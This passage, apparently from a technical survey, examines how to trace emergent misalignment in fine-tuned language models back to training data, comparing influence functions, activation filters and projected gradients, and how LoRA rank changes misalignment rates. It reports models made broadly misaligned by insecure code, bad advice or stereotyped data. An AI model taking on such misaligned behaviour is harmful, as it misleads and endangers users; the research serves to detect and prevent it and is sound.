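Steps 2 to 4 are large simplifications, and step 4 also changes what the score measures. Suppose a training example gives a grim but accurate answer to a history question, and the model would already have written much the same thing. The vector filter gives the example a high score because the text looks evil. Projection difference gives it a score near zero, which is more sensible because training on an answer the model already gives changes little.

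### The experiments in *Concept Influence*

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples, retrained after deleting or keeping different fractions, and used a judge model to score the replies for evilness.

All the methods found examples whose removal changed the model, with one exception described below. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1% with the full dataset to about 10% with the selected examples. Using the trait as the query worked best on all four datasets. The activation shortcuts beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training text resembles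 the behaviour being tested.

They also timed the methods on 1,000 examples:

| Method | What it computes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Parameter gradients | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Parameter gradients | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | Activations and the model's own answers | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Activations | 57 s |

The times for the gradient methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. At these speeds, 6,000 examples would take nearly two hours with influence functions and just under six minutes with the vector filter.

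But these gradients take more compute than those in the earlier sections. At the speed that Choe and colleagues measured for LoGra, computing compressed features for 6,000 answers of 300 tokens also takes about six minutes. This comparison is rough because the models, hardware and text lengths differ. A vector filter needs only a forward pass, while a gradient also needs a backward pass and so takes about three times as much work in total. The filter's advantage is therefore much smaller than twentyfold.

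Another advantage of the shortcuts over compression is that they run on the original model, so a developer can screen a dataset before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues tried this on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

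### Where activations fall short

The exception was wrong maths, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. A wrong sum doesn't read as evil, so there is little reason to expect the text to point along the evil direction. The relevant signal is how training on it changes the model, and setting $M$ to the identity removes that part of the formula. In their summary of *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues accordingly recommend gradients when the training data looks very different from the behaviour, and activations when the two are similar.

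Activation methods also need a direction for the trait, so the investigator must know what to look for. They outperformed ordinary influence functions, but perhaps partly because the influence functions used a weak query. Kowal and colleagues averaged the gradients of the most evil replies but, unlike Paulo and colleagues, did not subtract the gradients of good ones, so the query would also have contained whatever all replies have in common.

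Other results favour activations more strongly. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and had each method delete half of the data:

| Method | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
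| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each text | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC deleted more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. If each figure comes from 800 replies, EK-FAC beat random deletion by about one standard error, which could be chance.

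This result seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, partly because the tests allowed different numbers of deletions. If a method may delete as many examples as there are bad ones, it does best by labelling them correctly, which a model that reads the text does almost perfectly. If it may delete only some of the bad examples, the ranking among them matters, and Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC was good at that. But this difference doesn't explain why the activation method also did better than EK-FAC with fewer correct deletions. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC queries may have been less well suited to the behaviour, or gradient scores may be less reliable than the career results suggest.

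Their main experiment cast doubt on all of these methods. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 25,000 general examples and tried to remove seven ordinary habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10% of examples that any method ranked highest generally did no better than deleting examples at random, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. The habit of validating users' feelings survived even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Most of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone.

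Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's character and habits, and that almost any chat data brings them out. If emergent misalignment works in a similar way, as Wang and colleagues' persona explanation suggests, many different examples could bring out the same bad character. Deleting the strongest of them would then help only a little, as happened with the career advice.

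Activation methods have also worked on datasets that were not deliberately poisoned. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied OLMo 2 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. To trace this behaviour to the training data, they compared the change in activations on test prompts with the change on each training pair. Deleting the pairs this comparison flagged and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour, according to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same work.

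### Neither study isolates the cost of compression

Paulo and colleagues did not compute full-model gradients or report a cosine from unprojected adapter gradients. Their good results therefore show that projected adapter gradients can work, but not how much better full-model or unprojected gradients would have been. Their comparison with EK-FAC partly addresses this. Quirke and colleagues used uncompressed gradients for EK-FAC in their own accuracy test. If Paulo and colleagues did the same, then projecting the gradients and dropping the Hessian together made their results only slightly worse. But the comparison can't separate those two effects, and it doesn't cover full-model gradients because both scores used only the adapter.

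Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC gradients from the attention layers but don't say whether these were gradients of the adapter or of the full weights. They tested a different shortcut, skipping layers. Scores from every fifth or sixth layer correlated above 0.9 with scores from all layers in almost every setting, but only at 0.6 to 0.7 for medical advice and wrong maths. They didn't test how skipping layers affected retrained models.

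Reddy and colleagues compressed much further, keeping only 64 numbers per layer for each example. Their scores separated insecure code from secure code well for Mistral but poorly for Qwen, and compression may or may not explain the poor result. The effect of projection is similarly hard to isolate in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which covers both adapters and full fine-tuning, because its projected baselines, with 65,536 and 8,192 values, also compute their scores differently.

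In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with adapters on invented facts, so only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top $N$. On one task, the unprojected dot product and the projected LoGra both found fewer than 35%. EK-FAC found 70% when each fact had one document and 45% when each had 50. Because the dot product did poorly even without projection, projection can't be the main reason for the failures, at least for facts learned through an adapter.

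The larger problem was that the gradient of the usual loss contains the same factor $1-p$ that TRAK applies to its log-odds gradients, with $p$ now the probability of a single token. Once the model has learned a fact, $p$ is close to 1 on the tokens that state it, so their gradients nearly vanish. In one of the hardest settings, Yu and colleagues found 1% of the right documents with the plain dot product, 35% after switching to log-odds, and all of them after also averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

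The change of loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% with the standard score. Park and colleagues found the opposite on images, where dropping the factor $1-p$ made TRAK less accurate, so the best loss probably depends on the task. None of these studies reports trying the changed loss on emergent misalignment, and one epoch of training may not make the model confident enough for the problem to arise.

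Bad advice does resemble the hard case in another respect, since thousands of documents teach the same behaviour. Testing compression directly on bad advice would take little compute. An investigator could fully fine-tune a model on one advice dataset, score the examples separately with full gradients, projected gradients and a stand-in adapter, then retrain without the top fifth or without the bottom fifth under each method. With 12 retrainings per condition, this would take 72 runs, plus 12 for random deletion, each of about 295 steps.

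## What misalignment from rank-one adapters says about the losses

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that a LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, was enough to make a language model broadly misaligned. This is indirect evidence about what compressed gradient features lose. It is roughly right to infer that features covering only a few directions of each gradient keep nearly everything that matters when the investigator uses the same adapter that the developer trained, but the inference is wrong for a fully fine-tuned model. The finding is also a poor reason to train at a lower rank, because the rank can change how misaligned a model becomes.

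### One vector in one layer

The smallest version of the setup adds a single adapter to Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model with about 14 billion parameters. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) rebuilds it with three random seeds, on a mixture of half bad medical advice and half ordinary chats. The adapter sits in layer 24, on the matrix that returns the feed-forward block's result to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. With $u$ and $v$ standing, as before, for the column of $B$ and the row of $A$, and $s$ for the constant that multiplies the adapter, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes by

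$$s\,(v\cdot x)\,u .$$

Whatever the text, the adapter can only add more or less of the same vector $u$. It has 18,944 trainable numbers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, rebuilt the setup on the same model with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions and collected 50 replies to each. Misaligned replies appeared soon after training on the risky advice began. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a related effect on a model's bias towards harmless tasks in the user messages it predicts. Public rank-one adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on dangerous sports or financial advice, removed about half of that bias, although their training data contained nothing about users' preferences. Paulo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as reproducible from full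 fine-tuning down to rank one.

Rao and colleagues still doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as the early papers suggested. Turner and colleagues described a sharp transition during training in which the adapter's vectors change direction and misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues found one change of direction near step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment, and later rounds had many such changes.

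Rao and colleagues also alternated risky and safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. So a rank-one adapter can misalign the model, but how lasting the effect is depends partly on a superficial feature, the length of the answers.

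### From a low-rank change to low-rank features

A rank-one change can misalign a model, but this does not imply that the harmful change is low-rank. Even if it is, it does not follow that low-rank features lose little.

A small change can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the change that training made. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made 21% of the model's replies misaligned. They estimated a "persona direction", the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned replies, and removed it from the activations in a band of layers. Misalignment fell to 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the persona direction from every layer cut misalignment to 3% but made the replies less coherent. A single direction therefore accounted for much of the misalignment, but not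 all of it.

Drake and Eberstadt also reduced the weight update to its $R$ strongest directions. Misalignment rose steadily with $R$, to nearly the rate of the full update, and they conclude that full fine-tuning had spread the harmful change over many directions. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they pushed the activations away from the persona direction throughout training on the medical advice. Averaged over three seeds, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, whereas pushing along random directions did not raise it. They think training compensated for the push. Whatever the mechanism, the result is hard to reconcile with the harm depending on one fixed direction.

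The step from a low-rank change to low-rank features has a different gap. An attribution score compares the query gradient with a training gradient, so what matters is how much of the query gradient the features keep. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a gradient on which the adapter can act. If the query gradient $G_q$ lies wholly in that part, then

$$\langle G_q,\,G_i\rangle = \langle \Pi G_q,\,G_i\rangle = \langle \Pi G_q,\,\Pi G_i\rangle ,$$

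and the features lose nothing, however much of the training gradient $G_i$ they discard. A rank-one adapter that misaligns a model shows that moving along its directions strengthens the behaviour. It doesn't show that the rest of the query gradient is small. A query gradient of $(3,4)$ has a clear component along the first axis, but a feature that keeps only this axis keeps 9/25, or 36%, of its squared length.

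The noise from random projection depends on the lengths of the two gradients and on the number of values kept. It is the same however many directions the behaviour uses, so the finding has no bearing on random projection either.

### Tracing a model through the adapter that trained it

When a developer fine-tunes a model with an adapter, ignoring the frozen weights loses nothing, because training never changed them. Paulo and colleagues worked with such a model, and their rank-32 adapter scores picked out the more damaging examples.

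With a single rank-one adapter, the features are also very small. The 18,944 numbers take 38 KB per example in half precision, or about 230 MB for 6,000 examples, so there is no need for random projection. For one token in the query and one in the training example, the score, leaving out a constant factor, is

$$(u\cdot\delta_q)(u\cdot\delta_i)(x_q\cdot x_i) \;+\; (v\cdot x_q)(v\cdot x_i)(\delta_q\cdot\delta_i),$$

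where $x$ is again the layer's input and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The first term is large when both texts call for the same change in the amount of $u$ and the layer receives similar inputs for both. If the inputs have little in common, this term is small even when both texts call for more of $u$. The adapter may thus store the harm in one vector, and yet a given piece of car advice can have little effect on a given reply about robbing a bank.

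The scores can still rank the examples badly. Nearly every example in a bad-advice dataset teaches the narrow task of giving bad advice, so its gradient mostly reflects that task, and its contribution to broad misalignment may be a small remainder. Suppose that every training gradient has length 1. Its component along a narrow-task direction varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its component along a broad-misalignment direction varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the query gradient has a component of 0.3 along the narrow direction and 0.95 along the broad one, the two sources contribute

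$$0.3\times0.05 = 0.015 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\times0.01 = 0.0095$$

to the spread of the scores. The narrow task dominates the ranking, although the query consists almost entirely of the broad behaviour. The correlation between the scores and the broad component is only 0.54. Reducing the query's narrow component to 0.1 raises it to 0.89.

An uncompressed gradient would have the same problem, because the problem comes from the choice of query. The weighting that Paulo and colleagues used subtracts what good and bad replies have in common. But many of their test questions ask for advice, and the bad replies to those questions differ from the good ones in being bad advice, so that difference stays in the query. Questions about the model's worldview are further from the training data, so a query built only from them should contain less of the narrow task.

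The distinction matters because a model can learn the narrow task without the broad behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the share of insecure code in its output rose from 3% at step 11 to 14% at step 67, but no more than 0.75% of its replies were misaligned at any checkpoint. A score that mostly measured how well an example taught insecure coding would not have predicted broad misalignment in that model.

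The adapter's vectors change direction during training, so the scores also depend on the checkpoint used. The results of Rao and colleagues suggest that looking for a single sharp change in direction won't identify the right checkpoint, so it is safer to score several checkpoints spread over the run, as LESS does.

### Tracing a fully fine-tuned model through an adapter added later

An adapter that the investigator adds to a fully fine-tuned model covers only some of the changes that training made. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let the adapter have

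$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, the top row of $G$, and the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$, the left column of $G$. Both are zero. Small changes to $A$ and $B$ can alter the top row and left column of the combined matrix, but they have no first-order effect on the bottom-right entry, which is the only entry that full fine-tuning on this example would change.

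The omission can also reverse a ranking. Let the query and two training examples have the gradients

$$G_q = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With full gradients, $G_1$ scores 1 and $G_2$ scores 0.1. With adapter gradients, $G_1$ scores 0 and $G_2$ scores 0.2. Cosine similarity increases the error for $G_2$. The adapter gradients of the query and of $G_2$ point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, whereas the cosine of the full gradients is 0.10. Dividing by the lengths hides how little of the query gradient was left.

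In a large matrix, a badly placed adapter covers very little. If its directions have no relation to the gradient, an adapter of rank $r$ on a $d$ by $d$ matrix can act on an average share of

$$\frac{2r}{d} - \frac{r^2}{d^2}$$

of the gradient's squared length. For $d = 4{,}096$, this is 0.05% at rank 1 and 1.6% at rank 32. A fresh adapter, with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, at least behaves like a random projection, so its scores are right on average. But at rank one it has a single random row per matrix. Even when two texts give the layer identical inputs, the standard deviation of the score is then 1.4 times the true value.

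An investigator can keep more of the gradient by choosing the adapter's directions. *LoRA-GA²* (2026), which concerns training rather than attribution, describes LoRA as a form of gradient compression. How much a rank-$r$ adapter can keep depends on the gradient's singular values, which measure its strength along separate directions. If they are 3, 2 and 1, the best rank-one adapter keeps $9/14$, or 64%, of the squared length, and a badly chosen one may keep nothing. *LoRA-GA²* recommends matching the adapter to directions that persist throughout full fine-tuning, not just those of the first step. For attribution, the adapter's directions should likewise cover as much of the query gradient as possible.

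Training the stand-in adapter on the same data is another way to choose directions, but they can be the wrong ones. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the persona direction and the change that each kind of training made to Qwen2.5-32B's activations. It was +0.14 with a rank-32 adapter and −0.08 with full fine-tuning. To check for a small harmful component in the full update, they again kept only its strongest directions, and the cosine was negative however many they kept. If we used an adapter trained on this data, we would therefore be explaining a movement along the persona direction opposite to the fully fine-tuned model's.

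Reusing an adapter trained on another dataset looks no more promising. Drake and Eberstadt extracted persona directions from models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data. After they corrected for activations varying more along some directions than others, the cosine was 0.27 for the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs.

Some evidence conflicts with this. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured a model's activations along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on misinformation and risky financial advice, using both full fine-tuning and rank-16 adapters. The seven measurements shifted in nearly the same direction under both methods (cosine at least 0.91, median 0.98).

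That is encouraging for a stand-in adapter, but the measure is coarse. In the Llama and Gemma models, fine-tuning on harmless maths problems moved the seven numbers in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful data, so a high cosine may partly reflect what any fine-tuning does. Two models can also have similar averages even if different training examples caused their behaviour. An investigator with a fully fine-tuned model can avoid the issue by using LoGra to project the gradients of the original weight matrices, which requires no trained adapter.

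### Lowering the rank to save space

Going from rank 32 to rank 1 makes an index of adapter gradients 32 times smaller, but random projection to 256 values per matrix saves far more space and doesn't change the model. Lowering the rank means training a new model, which may misbehave for different reasons.

Drake and Eberstadt found that it may not even misbehave to the same degree. They trained adapters of four ranks on the insecure-code dataset with Qwen2.5-32B and judged 800 replies from each. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

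| Rank | Misaligned, share of all replies | Misaligned, share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

In their main comparison, 0.3% of replies were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 3.4% with rank-32 adapters. The second column of percentages is included because models trained at higher ranks often answered ordinary questions with code, which seldom counts as misaligned. Prose fell from about 80% of replies at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64. Misalignment within the prose fell too, so the switch to code can't fully explain the decline, although the rank-64 figure is based on only about a hundred replies.

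Each row comes from a single training run. Elsewhere in the study, figures for rank 32 range from 3.4% to 4.8%, so a gap of two or three points between neighbouring rows may be chance. The gap between rank 1 and rank 64 is much too large to be sampling error, though only repeated runs could show how much it varies between seeds.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so strengthening an existing persona that tends to write bad code is an easier way to lower the training loss. With more capacity, training can build the narrow skill instead. They found that moving the original model's activations towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, at a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero, so the persona no longer helped. But the slope on secure code was also substantial, at −0.37,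 so much of this effect isn't specific to harmful data.

### Misalignment that rises with rank

Two other 2026 studies found the opposite trend. Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 on three datasets (sycophantic replies, insecure code and bad medical advice). Misalignment rose with rank, from 7% to 23% to 29% on average over four models, and from 0% to 10% to 23% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Switching from rank-16 adapters to full fine-tuning on subtle misinformation raised Qwen's rate from 12–18% to 28–34%.

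Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned the vision-language model Gemma3-4B on 1,500 racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces, then tested it on ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A judge model's misalignment score rose from 39 at adapter rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. On questions without pictures, the score was about 1 at rank 8 and 41 at rank 128. In the work on user messages, too, rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B removed far more of the bias towards harmless tasks than rank-one adapters did.

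| Models | Training data | Result by rank | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 10.4% at 1, 1.3% at 64 | Coherent misaligned replies, as a share of all replies |
| Four models of 7–9 billion parameters | Sycophancy, insecure code, bad medical advice | 7% at 4, 29% at 128 | Misaligned replies, leaving out code, refusals and incoherent text |
| Gemma3-4B | Stereotyped answers about faces | 39 at 8, 71 at 256 | Average severity from 0 to 100, worst of three replies |

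These numbers measure different things, so it makes little sense to compare their levels. The Gemma3-4B figure is an average, not a rate, so 39 could mean that every answer was mildly bad or that a minority were very bad. Taking the worst of three replies also inflates it. If a model gives a bad reply 20% of the time, the worst of three is bad 49% of the time. Gulati and Raval checked that the average of the three replies follows the same trend.

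They report the same score, 39.12 with an error of 1.51, for rank 8 and for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so one of the scores may be a copying mistake. The rise with rank doesn't depend on this score alone, because scores on text-only questions also rise.

### Why the trends differ

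The measures alone can't explain why one result is a rise and the other a fall, so the explanation must lie in the data, the models or the training. The kind of data seems most important. Wrong medical advice and racist remarks are openly harmful, whereas the harm in insecure code is less obvious. Drake and Eberstadt saw this difference under full fine-tuning, where bad medical advice misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and insecure code did not. They propose that openly harmful data is closer to broad misalignment, so learning the task well is enough to cause it. If so, a higher rank would increase misalignment from bad advice and reduce it from insecure code.

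The results of Nghiem and colleagues loosely fit this account. They included insecure code but averaged it with the other two datasets. In one of their Llama runs, insecure code gave only 4% misaligned replies, while the average over the three datasets for Llama at rank 16 was 27%. So the other two datasets probably caused most of the rise.

Model size also matters. Drake and Eberstadt repeated their experiment on Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The decline appeared only at 32 billion, a size that neither of the other studies tested. Rao and colleagues misaligned the 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice, so a general resistance to small adapters can't explain the low figure for insecure code. The pattern also doesn't hold for every large model, since full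 fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

Rank also affects how fast an adapter learns. At the first training step, $B$ is zero and Adam changes each of its entries by the learning rate $\eta$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss then falls by approximately

$$\eta\, s \sum_{a,b}\big|(GA^\top)_{ab}\big| .$$

The matrix $GA^\top$ has $r$ columns with entries of similar size at any rank, so the drop is proportional to $s\,r$. How $s$ depends on the rank is a setting, usually written in terms of a constant $\alpha$:

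| Setting | Multiplier $s$ | First drop in the loss grows with |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ equal to the rank | $1$ | $r$ |
| Fixed $\alpha$, standard LoRA | $\alpha/r$ | nothing, it stays the same |
| Fixed $\alpha$, rank-stabilised LoRA | $\alpha/\sqrt r$ | $\sqrt r$ |

Gulati and Raval set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, so their rank-256 adapter started learning about 32 times as fast as their rank-8 adapter. Each had only one pass over the data, so some of the rise from 39 to 71 may come from this faster start rather than from the extra directions. This explanation fits Nghiem and colleagues less well, because they used a fixed $\alpha$ of 64 in their main experiments. If they also used it when comparing ranks, all their adapters started learning at about the same speed.

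The multiplier may also be one reason why Rao and colleagues didn't see the same transition when they tried to reproduce the rank-one results. *Correct, Don't Delete* notes that the released rank-one setup has an $\alpha$ of 512, although the reported value is 256. At rank one, the larger value doubles the first drop in the loss. Rao and colleagues used 256, so their adapter may have learned more slowly than the original.

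For tracing misalignment, it matters more that the misalignment rate changes with adapter rank than which way it changes. In Nghiem and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 7B experiments, lowering the rank from 16 to 4 removed the misaligned replies, which leaves no behaviour to build a query from. With insecure code and Qwen2.5-32B, lowering the rank from 32 to 1 doubled the rate of misaligned replies, and the top-ranked training examples might then be those that strengthen a persona the rank-32 model relied on less. Training Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice at several ranks, with the learning speed held equal, would best separate the explanations. Drake and Eberstadt predict that even low-rank adapters would become misaligned in that setting, but they didn't run the experiment.
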